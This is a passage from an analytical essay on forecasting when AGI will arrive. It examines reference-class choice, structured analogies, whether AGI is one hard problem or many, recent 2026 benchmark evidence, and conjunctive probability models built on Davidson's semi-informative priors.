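The premise is plausible enough to keep the class, and the rating "somewhat informative" seems about right, though possibly generous. The resulting ceiling of 1/130 should not overrule stronger evidence about how difficult AGI is.

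### Rules for choosing a class

Philosophers have looked for a rule that would solve the reference class problem and make these judgements unnecessary. Manheim illustrates the problem by asking how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. Possible classes include men in North Korea, who have a life expectancy of 68, and dictators of small countries. Another is Kim's family, in which his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82.

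Davidson describes his probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances. Such a belief can be about AGI alone, without mentioning a class. Jonathan Fuller made a similar suggestion about medicine, arguing that a doctor's probability should be a credence, or degree of belief, about the individual patient. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that the doctor still faces the reference class problem when deciding which objective considerations should constrain that credence.

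Devanesan relies here on Alan Hájek, a philosopher who also reviewed Davidson's report. Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability that is informative enough to guide decisions. His partial solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. AGI then has one probability given that it is the goal of a scientific field and another given that it would transform society, and neither is *the* probability of AGI. Hájek concedes that people still have to work out which conditional probability to act on.

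Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible advice for an insurer with millions of customers. For AGI, the result depends on how strictly one reads "reliable". On a strict reading, only mathematical conjectures qualify among the four classes, and Davidson finds that class the least informative. On a looser reading, several classes qualify, but none lies inside another, so none is the narrowest. Some transformative developments were never the goal of a scientific field, and most goals of scientific fields wouldn't transform society. Using only the cases that belong to both classes would leave a handful at best. A narrow enough description leaves no other cases to compare with, as with Manheim's class of dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after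 giving up his nuclear programme, which contains only Kim.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested splitting a class by a feature only when the split changes the frequency of the outcome. A forecaster would keep splitting until no further feature changed that frequency. This rule replaces an impression of similarity with something measurable. If technologies with many parts take longer to develop than technologies with few, the number of parts is relevant, and AGI belongs in whichever group it matches.

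Davidson's list of 11 technologies is too short to show reliably whether a feature affects how long a technology takes to develop. Suppose someone divides the list into six technologies with many parts and five with few. If durations are exponential, the typical durations of the two groups would have to differ by a factor of about 3.5 to be significant at the 95% level. Under the Akaike information criterion, a more lenient standard that balances a model's fit against its number of parameters, a factor of about 2.4 would be enough. A feature that doubled development time would matter a great deal to the forecast, but it would probably go undetected under either standard. The forecaster therefore has to rely on an argument for why such a feature should matter.

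### Loose analogies

Some critics think this sort of reasoning gets more respect than it has earned. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) lists things people call an outside view, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. The evidence in favour of the outside view comes mostly from reference class forecasting, which Kokotajlo thinks was the term's original meaning. The other methods benefit from its good reputation. He had the impression that only about 20% of the uses he heard involved a reference class.

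Kokotajlo also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy. An analogy can rest on a few cases and weak similarities, while a reference class should have a larger sample of cases that resemble each other much more closely. *The Outside View's Domain*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes fun of people who ignore the difference. In it, Plato observes that waking comes from sleeping and wants to reason the same way about life and death. His companion objects that they are different things, and Plato answers that researchers have shown that the outside view predicts better. But that research concerned things like software projects, so it doesn't support comparing death to sleep.

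By Kokotajlo's own standard, Davidson's four classes are closer to analogies than to the class of 30 railway tunnels, though Kokotajlo names them as an example of the proper use because they come with data. One class has 11 cases, one has two, and one has no finished cases. The mathematical conjectures are the only large sample, and their resemblance to AGI is weak. The classes still have some value, but the success of reference class forecasting in construction is no reason to trust the 1/300. Any trust in it has to come from Davidson's arguments for each class.

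In a critical review posted under the essay, a reader accepts much of this but not the proposal to stop using the term "outside view". The reviewer argues that people also misuse the words "truth" and "entropy", yet the concepts are still useful. Another reply defends the distinction between looking for patterns (the outside view) and looking at mechanisms (the inside view). Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder recommendation, to ask people what they mean by the term, very sensible, but stood by his original proposal. The milder recommendation is enough for AGI forecasts. Someone who reports a 4% chance "on the outside view" should say which cases it came from and how many there were.

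Another of Kokotajlo's complaints applies more directly to Davidson. Many people believe that good forecasters average several outside and inside views, using weights chosen by intuition. According to Kokotajlo, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran the best-known forecasting tournaments, doesn't recommend this method, and the tournaments don't support it. Davidson does something very similar in his final step, when he judges how informative each of the four constraints is and then combines them informally. He says openly that these judgements are subjective, which answers any charge of false precision but doesn't show that the judgements are accurate.

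### Every class assumes a model

Manheim makes the more basic objection that a forecaster must already have some idea of what causes the outcome in order to choose a class, so every outside view depends on an inside view. Manheim illustrates this with the price of Tesla shares, which stood at $1,800 when he wrote. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, so the share's own history was a bad guide, and the class of all other shares was a worse one.

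He then asks which class would help predict the impact of AI over a decade. He expects the economist Robin Hanson would choose technologies that people called game-changing but that had not yet attracted much investment. Yudkowsky might choose the evolution of intelligence, sped up to match the recent progress of computers. Hanson's class would seem natural to someone who sees AI as one more product, and Yudkowsky's to someone who sees it as a new kind of mind. Neither class can settle the disagreement, because each choice depends on the view in dispute.

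Davidson's classes have the same weakness. Someone who gives the most weight to scientific fields assumes that organised effort mainly determines whether a technology arrives, while someone who favours transformative developments assumes that society changes at a roughly steady rate whatever people are working on. A relevance weight is therefore partly a degree of belief in one of these rival theories of technological progress.

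Manheim proposes consulting several models. Luke Muehlhauser, who has also written on AI forecasting, had earlier argued for using several classes and suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". Each class may mislead in its own direction, so a forecaster who uses several depends less on a single bad choice. A commenter on Manheim's essay agrees that many weak outside views are probably better than one brittle one, but warns against a simple average, because some classes are much less applicable than others and some are so closely related that they amount to one class counted twice. Two of Davidson's four classes partly overlap in this way. Both concern technologies that scientific fields are trying to build, so a forecaster who misjudges how such fields work will go wrong on both.

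Another comment on the essay says the weights should reflect how relevant each class is, how complex a model it requires, and whether its biases offset those of the others. But nobody can list all the possible classes. Davidson's 11 technologies alone could form 2,047 classes. The classes that come to mind reflect the forecaster's own experience, so the commenter recommends a wider range of uncertainty than the chosen classes would suggest.

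Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing but not the right answer. Someone who understands that share prices move roughly at random will stop looking for companies that resemble Tesla and ask how much Tesla's price usually fluctuates. The exact choice of class then matters much less. In general, he expects combining causal understanding with reference classes to work better than searching for better classes.

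This is good advice for forecasting share prices, but the person who went into isolation in 1956 could follow only part of it. They could model progress as depending on time, labour and computing power, but the thought experiment rules out the information needed to model how AI systems learn or which abilities they still lack. Within those limits, weighting several classes may be the best that anyone can do.

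### Does weighting by similarity improve forecasts?

So far this has been a matter of argument. A few researchers have tested whether careful judgements of similarity produce better forecasts.

Green and Armstrong ran the most detailed of these tests. They wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguising those that had already happened, and asked experts to predict how each would end by choosing from three to six possible outcomes. The conflicts included a hostile takeover bid and a dispute between two countries over water. Some experts made their predictions without help. Others listed similar past conflicts, described the similarities and differences, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one of the options. The researchers then used the outcome of the highest-rated analogy as the forecast, even if the expert expected a different one.

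Averaged over the eight conflicts, the experts working without help were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time (one-tailed p = 0.04). The published version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), also reports 60% accuracy among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

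Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but the water dispute and a pay dispute in professional sport account for about three-quarters of the net gain. In the eighth, a nurses' dispute, unaided experts did better, by 73% to 57%. The researchers also didn't assign experts to methods at random. They moved experts who were asked for analogies but couldn't think of any into the unaided group. These experts did slightly better than the rest of that group, so moving them probably didn't exaggerate the benefit of structured analogies.

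The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the similarity ratings. The experts who used structured analogies had to recall past cases, write down the differences and accept a mechanical rule, and any of these steps could have improved their forecasts. To show that the ratings helped, one would have to compare these forecasts with ones that weighted the same analogies equally.

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two tests that bear more closely on the question. In the first, on private equity investment decisions, a reference class of analogies performed better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew well, which supports looking beyond the first comparison that comes to mind. In the second, on film revenues, similarity-based forecasting produced better forecasts than regression models. This method combines a reference class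 with judgements of how similar each case is to the new one.

The simplest way to weight cases by similarity is to multiply each past outcome by its similarity score, add up the results and divide by the sum of the scores. Suppose three past projects took 40, 100 and 200 years, and a forecaster rates their similarity to AGI at 8, 5 and 2. The weighted average is 81 years. A plain average gives 113 years, and Green and Armstrong's rule of using only the closest case gives 40. If these figures are treated as median waits as judged in 1956, they give forecasts of 6.2%, 5.2% and 8.3%, respectively, for AGI by the end of 2036. Lovallo and colleagues beat a regression model using similarity judgements, which shows that such judgements can contain useful information but not which of these three rules is best.

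More recent work on company sales tries to make the choice of class less subjective. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* looks for companies similar to the one being forecast, and *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) extends the approach to several measures of similarity at once. Companies report their sales every year, so researchers can check which measures would have given good forecasts and keep those.

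Forecasters cannot yet check their relevance weights for AGI against outcomes. Films, investments and companies provide a steady supply of finished cases, so a forecaster who gives too much weight to a film's budget will eventually find out. Even then, feedback can take months or years, and McKinsey Quarterly attributes some of the over-optimism about films and large capital projects to this delay. AGI forecasters have had no feedback on any relevance weight in 70 years, and they will get none until AGI exists, when the forecast will no longer be needed.

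Construction has a further advantage over AGI because past projects have both a forecast and a completion date. The standard procedure uses these to estimate how predictable outcomes are, which determines how far to move from the planner's own figure toward the class average. If planners' past forecasts had a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes, a planner who expects a tunnel to take four years, in a class that averages ten, should move halfway and expect seven. This correlation can't be estimated for AGI, because no AGI project has been completed.

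The direction of the results probably carries over better than their size. Green and Armstrong describe an earlier experiment by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, who asked 123 people to estimate how long a computer assignment would take. Those who first thought of similar situations were less over-optimistic, especially if they described how those situations related to the assignment. Similarly, when Kahneman worked on a new school curriculum in Israel, his team expected to finish within 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague with long experience of such projects how similar teams had done. The colleague said that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The project took eight years. In both cases people ignored relevant experience until someone asked for it, and AI researchers could easily do the same.

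The curriculum expert also remembered projects that failed, but Davidson's list of 11 technologies leaves out failures. An exercise in the style of Green and Armstrong might recover some of them. The organiser could recruit veterans of long research programmes in fusion, genetics or spaceflight, including programmes that failed, and ask each veteran for as many comparable efforts as possible. The veterans would write down how each effort resembles and differs from AGI development before rating it, and the organiser would fix the rule for combining the ratings in advance. These steps would make it harder to choose classes that give a preferred answer.

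The results of such an exercise would still depend on how the organiser described AGI to the experts. Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to global warming, asking people with different viewpoints to suggest analogies to "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". Andrew Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, found the general approach appealing but the execution disturbingly flawed. One problem is the wording, since people looking for past alarms will remember scares, including many that came to nothing, and would list very different cases if they were looking for past findings in atmospheric science. Similarly, asking for analogies to "excitement about AGI" would produce a history of technological hype, while asking for analogies to "a research field's central goal" would produce something close to Davidson's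 11 technologies.

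## Is AGI one hard problem or many?

The imagined forecaster in Davidson's toy example discounted hard computer science problems because AGI seemed more like a large collection of them. The reasoning has three steps:

1. AGI requires many abilities or breakthroughs.
2. Each of these is a hard problem in its own right.
3. Therefore, the time people take to solve one hard problem is a poor guide to how long AGI will take.

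If this collection argument works, it also counts against mathematical conjectures, since each conjecture is a single problem.

The first premise follows almost directly from Davidson's definition. A system that can do virtually any cognitive task must be able to see, remember, plan and use language, and excelling at three of these doesn't make up for lacking the fourth. Some measures of AGI obscure this requirement. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten components, each worth 10% of the total score, so a system with full marks on nine components and nothing on the tenth would score 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets great strength in one area hide a complete absence in another. The two papers disagree only about partial scores, because under either approach a score of 100% requires full marks on every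 component.

The second premise is shakier, because it depends on how one cuts AGI into parts.

### How many problems are there?

Davidson describes four ways of dividing AGI. Each creates a different difficulty for someone who wants to count hard problems.

| Way of dividing AGI | Davidson's examples | Difficulty for the count |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs to automate | Driving, teaching, consulting | Jobs overlap, so progress on one may be progress on many |
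| Subfields of AI research | Vision, language, planning, social skills | Subfields reflect how researchers organise their work, and one method may serve several |
| Prerequisites | Exploration, hierarchical planning, memory, learning from few examples | Nobody knows the full list |
| Cognitive tasks | Human ability in virtually all cognitive domains | The number of tasks has no obvious limit, and most are small |

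Even a single theory of the mind can give very different counts. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to classify human abilities, has one general factor at the top, 16 broad abilities below it, and over 80 narrow ones at the bottom, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). *A Definition of AGI* derives its ten components from the same theory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also lists ten, which it calls cognitive faculties.

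Dividing AGI into ten components, as *A Definition of AGI* does, is no more natural than dividing it into another number. Visual processing is one of the ten, but *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models see, divides visual perception into 21 abilities. Splitting the other nine as finely would give about 210 parts in total.

Dividing AGI more finely makes the first premise look stronger and the second weaker. One of the 21 visual abilities is colour perception, which few people would compare with a problem that has a 25% chance of being solved in 20 years. The collection argument works only if the parts are large enough to be hard and separate enough that solving one doesn't solve the others. Nobody has shown how many such parts AGI has. The psychological lists can't settle the number, because psychologists made them to describe how people's abilities vary, and two abilities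 can be distinct in people even if engineers can produce both with the same method.

Davidson notes that the parts could be breakthroughs instead of abilities. This suits the argument better, because AI systems might become good at two different jobs, such as teaching and consulting, after the same breakthrough. The two jobs should then count as one part.

### What a class of single problems can still tell us

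If the two premises are true, single problems do give a poor direct estimate of how long AGI will take. But AGI can't arrive before people have solved every problem it contains. If even one of those is a typical hard computer science problem, with a 25% chance of being solved within 20 years, then the chance of AGI within 20 years of 1956 was at most 25%.

The same reasoning applies to conjectures. At a first-trial probability of 1/170, the formula gives a conjecture a 23% chance of success in the first 50 years. Davidson's optimistic estimate for technologies that serious fields are trying to build is 50% over the same period. A forecaster who believes that AGI contains at least one problem as hard as a typical notable conjecture should therefore reject the optimistic estimate. That belief is debatable, but it is a much weaker assumption than that AGI as a whole resembles a conjecture.

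The limit applies to the chance of AGI counted from the start of research, and it assumes that nobody had a long head start on the component problem. It doesn't cap the chance of AGI in a particular later decade, because by 2026 researchers may have long since solved the component but still lack something else that AGI requires. So the toy example's 7.1% for AGI by the end of 2036 isn't a strict upper limit.

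The collection argument is therefore a reason to lower the probability estimated from single problems, by an amount that depends on how many other problems there are and how closely they are linked. The class is still relevant, because AGI will take at least as long as any one of the problems it requires, though we can't tell from this how much longer.

Ignoring the class of hard computer science problems could push the forecast the wrong way. A forecaster who discarded it because AGI seems harder than a single problem could then choose a first-trial probability of 1/30, which is above the class's ceiling of 1/60 and so implies that AGI is easier. Ignoring the class does no harm in the toy example, because technologies that automate many tasks already impose a lower ceiling of 1/100.

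### Counting complexity twice

The correction also depends on how complex the cases in the reference class were. A moon landing required engines, guidance computers, heat shields and spacesuits, and its completion date reflects the time engineers needed for all of them. If a forecaster estimates AGI's duration from technologies like this, the estimate already allows for a project with many parts. Only complexity beyond what is normal for the class justifies a further correction.

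Davidson thinks the historical technologies he used probably had many parts too, but that AGI is particularly complex in this way. He gives this as a reason for choosing a central estimate as low as 1/300 for the first-trial probability. He advises readers to lower this probability for complexity only if they haven't already done so. Someone who halves his 1/300 to 1/600 because "AGI is really many problems" lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from 2.6% to 1.5%, but part of that reduction counts the same consideration twice.

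It is hard to say how large a part, because the 1/300 also corrects for failures missing from the list of 11 successful technologies. If 14 hopeless attempts are missing, correcting for them accounts for the whole drop from the list's uncorrected estimate of 1/76 and leaves no allowance for AGI's extra complexity. If only five are missing, most of the drop can be an allowance for complexity. A forecaster who thinks that many failures have gone unrecorded and that AGI is unusually complex could reasonably go below 1/300 without double counting.

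Proofs have many steps, and the time to resolve a conjecture includes the time to find them all, but mathematicians are still working towards one result. An estimate based on conjectures therefore needs a larger correction than one based on technologies, so the same discount would not suit both classes.

To judge whether AGI is unusually complex, a forecaster has to divide it and the past technology it is compared with into equally fine parts. If the forecaster counts 21 kinds of seeing in AGI, they should also count the valves in the moon rocket. Comparing 210 abilities with the moon landing as a single item would make AGI look far more complex only because of how the parts were counted.

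### Could one method solve many of the problems?

The main reply to the collection argument is that the problems may not need separate solutions. If one general method can produce vision, language and planning, then developing AGI mostly requires finding that method and applying it at sufficient scale. AGI would then be closer to a single hard problem, and a reference class of single hard problems would become relevant again.

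Davidson says that treating AGI as one problem is accurate only if all its parts are highly correlated with each other. If even two are independent, he considers a model with several problems better. But he also calls full independence "fairly unrealistic", because it implies that researchers who solved two of the problems with surprising ease would have no reason to expect the next one to be easier.

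Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) take the other side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They describe human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities that evolution favoured because they helped people survive. They argue that a specialist will beat a generalist when resources are limited, and that training one model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them when the tasks compete for the model's capacity. They think different AIs should handle protein folding and laundry folding.

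Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger case against a single system than against a single method. They accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. A laboratory could use one such method to train one system that specialises in proteins and another that specialises in laundry. Davidson's definition allows AGI to be a collection of narrower systems, so training specialists this way would be enough. The specialists' advantage also matters less for AGI, which only has to match people, than for the superhuman performance that Goldfeder and colleagues want. They reject the idea that one architecture will suffice for everything, but they support this mainly with general arguments about diversity in research. Their main example is the brain, which was not built by engineers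 who could reuse a method.

### Evidence that abilities improve together

By late 2026, language models were doing many things that researchers had once pursued in separate subfields. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes breakthrough-level performance in mathematics, programming and science. Some of the same models can also control robots. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted for its skill at using computers. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a test of robot control, ahead of models built specially for robots. Earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions to a separate robotics model, but Astra could specify exact positions for the robot's gripper.

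Problems that look separate can also turn out to be solvable with existing methods. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (Scientific American), the test's designer says he expected that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. A company did both with only cameras, by training its model on more demonstrations. A forecaster who had listed "a sense of touch" as a component problem for these tasks would have counted one problem too many.

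The RoboDojo result is less impressive in detail. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. The best specialised models did the reverse. Astra came first because enough of the 42 tasks rewarded general knowledge, and a few more precision tasks could have changed the order. The general method had extended to a new field, but it hadn't yet solved precise movement, which the specialised models handled best.

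### Evidence that they don't

Vision is the clearest case of an ability that lags behind the others. *Humanity's First Exam* consists of 544 questions that are easy for people, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text.

However, the 73% is a share of the errors, and the best models made few. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. If the same share applies to them, they got about 1.5% to 3% of all answers wrong because of vision. The 73% also depends on how many questions involve images. The small benefit of extra reasoning for vision is a better sign that vision is a separate problem, since extra reasoning improves another ability much more.

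Before GPT-6 Astra was added to its results, *HumanSightBench* tested eight models on 2,876 difficult visual questions, with three attempts at each. All eight models failed every attempt on the same 16% of questions, and on 62% of those about counting objects. These shared failures across companies suggest a weakness in their common approach, although similar training data could also be the cause.

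*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about images, sorted 8,573 failures by cause. Mistakes in perception caused 53% of them, mistakes in inferring things the image doesn't show directly caused 41%, and mistakes in abstract reasoning caused only 5%. So one part of a task can be nearly solved while another part still keeps the task from being solved.

*Lost in Perception* (2026) tested more directly how separable perception and reasoning are. The researchers gave models physics and geometry problems with diagrams, then supplied accurate descriptions to correct what the models had misperceived. The models then solved a substantial fraction of the problems they had previously failed, so many apparent failures of reasoning were failures of perception. The remaining problems required better reasoning. The study covered five models and none of the leading closed ones,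 so the balance between the two kinds of failure may differ in the strongest systems.

Robots show a similar unevenness. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models attempt ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for moving through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. Across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in total. Grasping was the persistent difficulty, even with a separate controller keeping the robot balanced.

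That controller matters for the number of hard problems to be solved. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. Newer models were substantially better. A general model and a specialised controller working together could count towards AGI as Davidson defines it, but someone still had to build the controller.

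Combining the parts can be a further problem. In Robots' Last Exam, another simulated test, the best model completed 46 of 80 short, separate tasks, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn*. All nine models failed all 16 tasks that involved carrying out a whole job with a simulated robot body. Some of this is because longer jobs give a model more chances to fail. If each step succeeded independently at the rate of 46 in 80, a five-step job would succeed only 6% of the time. The models would then need to perform each step much more reliably, but wouldn't necessarily need any new ability.

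Failures with laundry may not count against AGI, since the definition covers only cognitive tasks. But operating a robot remotely is arguably a cognitive task, because the operator contributes only perception and decisions. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) says that Tesla apparently had people remotely control the robots that served drinks at a 2024 event, because the hardware was good enough for the job and the software wasn't. A forecaster who counts remote operation as a cognitive task has at least one more hard problem to include than one who doesn't.

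### Uneven abilities and separate problems

Uneven performance doesn't by itself show that the problems are separate. Suppose one method will eventually reach human level in both mathematics and vision, but will take three years longer with vision. Halfway through those three years, AI would be excellent at mathematics and mediocre at vision. The same would be true if vision needed a breakthrough nobody had thought of. Telling these cases apart requires checking whether the weaker ability improves as the general method does.

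Kelly and colleagues chose their original questions in May and June 2026 partly because at least one of five models got them wrong. By November the best models answered nearly all the questions correctly, and *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) reports significant progress over the previous six months. But the improvement isn't always steady. GPT-6.2 Astra became more capable overall but worse at something basic. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi found that it could solve extremely hard problems but had trouble working out what its user wanted, a problem that had seemed solved.

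On balance, the evidence favours a small number of partly linked problems. A single method has improved too many abilities for AGI to plausibly consist of 21 or 80 independent problems. But extra reasoning does little to improve vision, and models that navigate perfectly are still poor at grasping, which counts against treating AGI as one problem.

People who know the field still disagree about how many obstacles remain. Understanding AI lists several for humanoid robots, which must learn new tasks as flexibly as people do, keep track of jobs that last for hours, run without breaking down, be cheap, and be safe enough to work near people. The article predicts that this will take many years and perhaps decades. *Robot-Use Agents*, a 2026 essay by a researcher at MIT, is more optimistic and suggests that general AI agents may soon be able to operate any robot. It names slow responses and doubtful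 reliability as the main remaining limits, and its author suspects people will overcome them.

The two lists differ partly because they describe different goals. Replacing a warehouse worker requires cheap, durable hardware, but AGI doesn't. Reliability is on both lists, and the real disagreement is about whether it is a separate problem or will keep improving along with everything else.

Without this evidence, the person who went into isolation in 1956 would know that AGI has many parts, but not which parts could be solved by the same method. Their forecast would have to allow for the possibility that AGI is a few separate problems and the possibility that it is a great many.

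## Estimating the time for many problems from data on single ones

A forecaster who thinks AGI requires solving several hard problems can still use data on single ones. The forecaster can use the data to estimate the chance that researchers solve one problem in a given period, then work out the chance that they solve all of them.

The hard computer science problems in the toy example had a first-trial probability of 1/61. By the usual formula, researchers have a 62.5% chance (100/160) of solving a given one within a century. Suppose AGI requires two such problems and they are independent, so that learning how one had gone would be no reason to change the estimate for the other. The chance of solving both within the century is then 62.5% × 62.5%, or 39%. For k problems it is 62.5% to the power k, which gives 24% for three and 9.5% for five.

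To compare these figures with other classes, one can convert each back into a first-trial probability for AGI as a whole. If P is the chance of success within 100 years, the first-trial probability is 1/N, where N = 100/P − 99. This gives about 1/157 for two problems, 1/311 for three and 1/950 for five.

The chance of solving one problem within t years of 1956 is t/(60 + t), which is 53.8% by the end of 2026 and 57.1% by the end of 2036. Cubing these gives 15.6% and 18.7% for solving all three problems. The difference of about 3 percentage points is the chance, judged in 1956, that researchers solve the last of the three during those ten years. Dividing it by the 84.4% chance that there is still no AGI at the end of 2026 gives a forecast of 3.6% for AGI by the end of 2036.

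| Independent component problems | Chance of solving all within 100 years | Equivalent first-trial probability | AGI by end of 2036, number already solved unknown | AGI by end of 2036, all known to be open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 1/61 | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 39% | 1/157 | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 24% | 1/311 | 3.6% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 1/950 | 1.6% | 0.0002% |

Assuming three problems, each at 1/61, gives an estimate very close to Davidson's central one of 1/300. This doesn't support his estimate, because the 1/61 comes from an invented figure for how often people solve hard computer science problems. The same correction gives a lower estimate when applied to real data on mathematical conjectures. At 1/170 per problem, the forecast for 2036 falls from 4.0% for one problem to 1.9% for two and 0.8% for three.

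The conversion to a single first-trial probability also depends on the horizon. Matching the three-problem chance at 50 years instead of 100 gives 1/483 rather than 1/311, and matching it at 200 years gives 1/240. No single value works at every date, because solving three problems early is much less likely than solving one early. In the basic formula, 1/483, 1/311 and 1/240 give forecasts for 2036 of 1.8%, 2.6% and 3.1%, all below the 3.6% from the full calculation. The converted figures are useful for comparing classes, but the forecast should come from the full calculation with several problems.

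### How many problems are already solved?

Someone who knows only that AGI didn't exist at the end of 2026 can conclude that at least one of the three problems is still open but can't tell how many are. Under the assumptions above, there is a 48% chance that one remains, a 41% chance that two remain and a 12% chance that all three do. The case where only one problem remains accounts for 94% of the 3.6%.

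If the forecaster knows that all three are open, that case is ruled out. Each problem has a 7.1% chance of being solved in the next ten years, so the chance that all three are solved is 7.1% cubed, or 0.04%, about a hundredth of the earlier forecast.

Davidson shows how strong this effect is by giving every problem Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, which is far too high. If the problems are independent and each remains unsolved in 2020 after 64 years of failure, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% with one problem left, 4% with two, and 0.8% with three, however many there were at the start. The longer-term forecast falls much less. With three problems left, the chance of AGI by 2120 is still 22%, because researchers have a century to solve them all.

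He puts this calculation in an appendix because it requires a judgement about what AI still can't do, which his thought experiment rules out. He also mentions, but doesn't model, the possibility that researchers have only recently begun work on the remaining problems. If there are three such problems, each with a first-trial probability of 1/61 and only five years of failure, each has a 13% chance of being solved within ten years, and the chance that all three are solved is 0.24%. That is still very low, but over six times the figure for problems that remain unsolved after 70 years of work.

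Multiplying the probabilities for a list of AI's current weaknesses, such as visual perception, grasping and reliability, can give a misleading estimate. The formula treats each problem as either solved or unsolved, so a problem on which researchers have made no progress since 1956 gets the same 7.1% as one where the best models already perform almost as well as people. Multiplying also requires the problems to be independent, and problems with different names may not be.

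### Independent and linked problems

Davidson calls the independence assumption "aggressive" and illustrates its strength with an extreme case. Suppose AGI requires solving 1,000 problems and researchers have solved 997 of them. Most people would expect the last three to follow fairly soon. Under the independence assumption, however, the 997 successes are irrelevant to the other three, which have each gone unsolved every year since 1956, so the model implies that all three are hard for unrelated reasons.

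The forecast changes greatly if the problems are equally difficult. Suppose all 1,000 have the same unknown annual chance of being solved. Solving 997 in 70 years suggests that this chance is about 8%, which gives an 18% chance of solving the last three within ten years. With independent problems at 1/61, the figure was 0.04%. The true chance is probably between the two, because the three unsolved problems are likely to be harder than average.

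Shared difficulty can lower the forecast as well as raise it, because failures on one problem count against the others, just as successes count in their favor. If there are only three problems and all are open, the forecaster has seen 70 failures on each and no successes. If the problems are equally hard, all 210 failures count against each of them, and the chance of solving all three by the end of 2036 is 0.02%, about a third lower than if the problems were independent.

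A shared solution is a stronger link. If one method would solve all three problems, either all of them get solved or none do, and the chance of solving them is the chance of finding that method. The forecast is then 7.1%, the same as for a single problem.

Most forecasters won't be sure whether the problems share a solution or are independent, and even a small probability of a shared solution makes a large difference. Suppose that in 1956 someone gave a 10% chance to all three problems having one solution and a 90% chance to their being independent, and that at the end of 2026 they learn that all three are open. The chance of this was 46% if the problems shared a solution, which requires only one failure, and 10% if they were independent, which requires three separate failures. Learning this therefore raises the probability of a shared solution from 10% to 34%. The forecast for 2036 becomes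 2.5%, almost 70 times the 0.04% from assuming independence.

Mathematics recently provided an example of hard problems that turned out to be linked. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's hundreds of results in October came from a single model, mostly working from a single prompt. Hindustan Times describes the results as covering the whole of mathematics, including algebra, geometry, probability and logic. So many results within weeks make sense only if something raised the chances for many problems at once. In mid-2025, djbinder recalls, the headline was still that AI had matched the world's best high-school students.

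However, a tool that helps with many problems won't necessarily solve all of them. Of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed, 372 had results, so three picked at random would have had only a 0.08% chance of all being among them. AGI requires solving every component problem, so even if a method makes most of them easy, AGI will still take at least as long as the hardest one that remains.

Even in 1956, a forecaster could have known that a new tool sometimes makes many problems tractable at once, so it was never safe to assume full independence. The figures for independent problems are best treated as a lower limit on the effect of shared methods, and the single-problem figure of 7.1% as the result when one method is enough.

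### Davidson's conjunctive and sequential models

Davidson calls AGI conjunctive if it requires achieving several separate things. His conjunctive model works like the calculation above. It assigns each component problem its own first-trial probability and its own 64 failures, then multiplies the results. It assumes only that at least one problem was unsolved in 2020.

The calculation above kept each problem's first-trial probability at 1/61, so adding problems lowered the chance of AGI within 100 years. Davidson instead keeps that chance at about 25%, the value implied by his first-trial probability of 1/300 for a single problem, and makes each problem easier as he adds more. Two problems then need a first-trial probability of about 1/100 each, three need 1/60, five need 1/30 and ten need 1/17.

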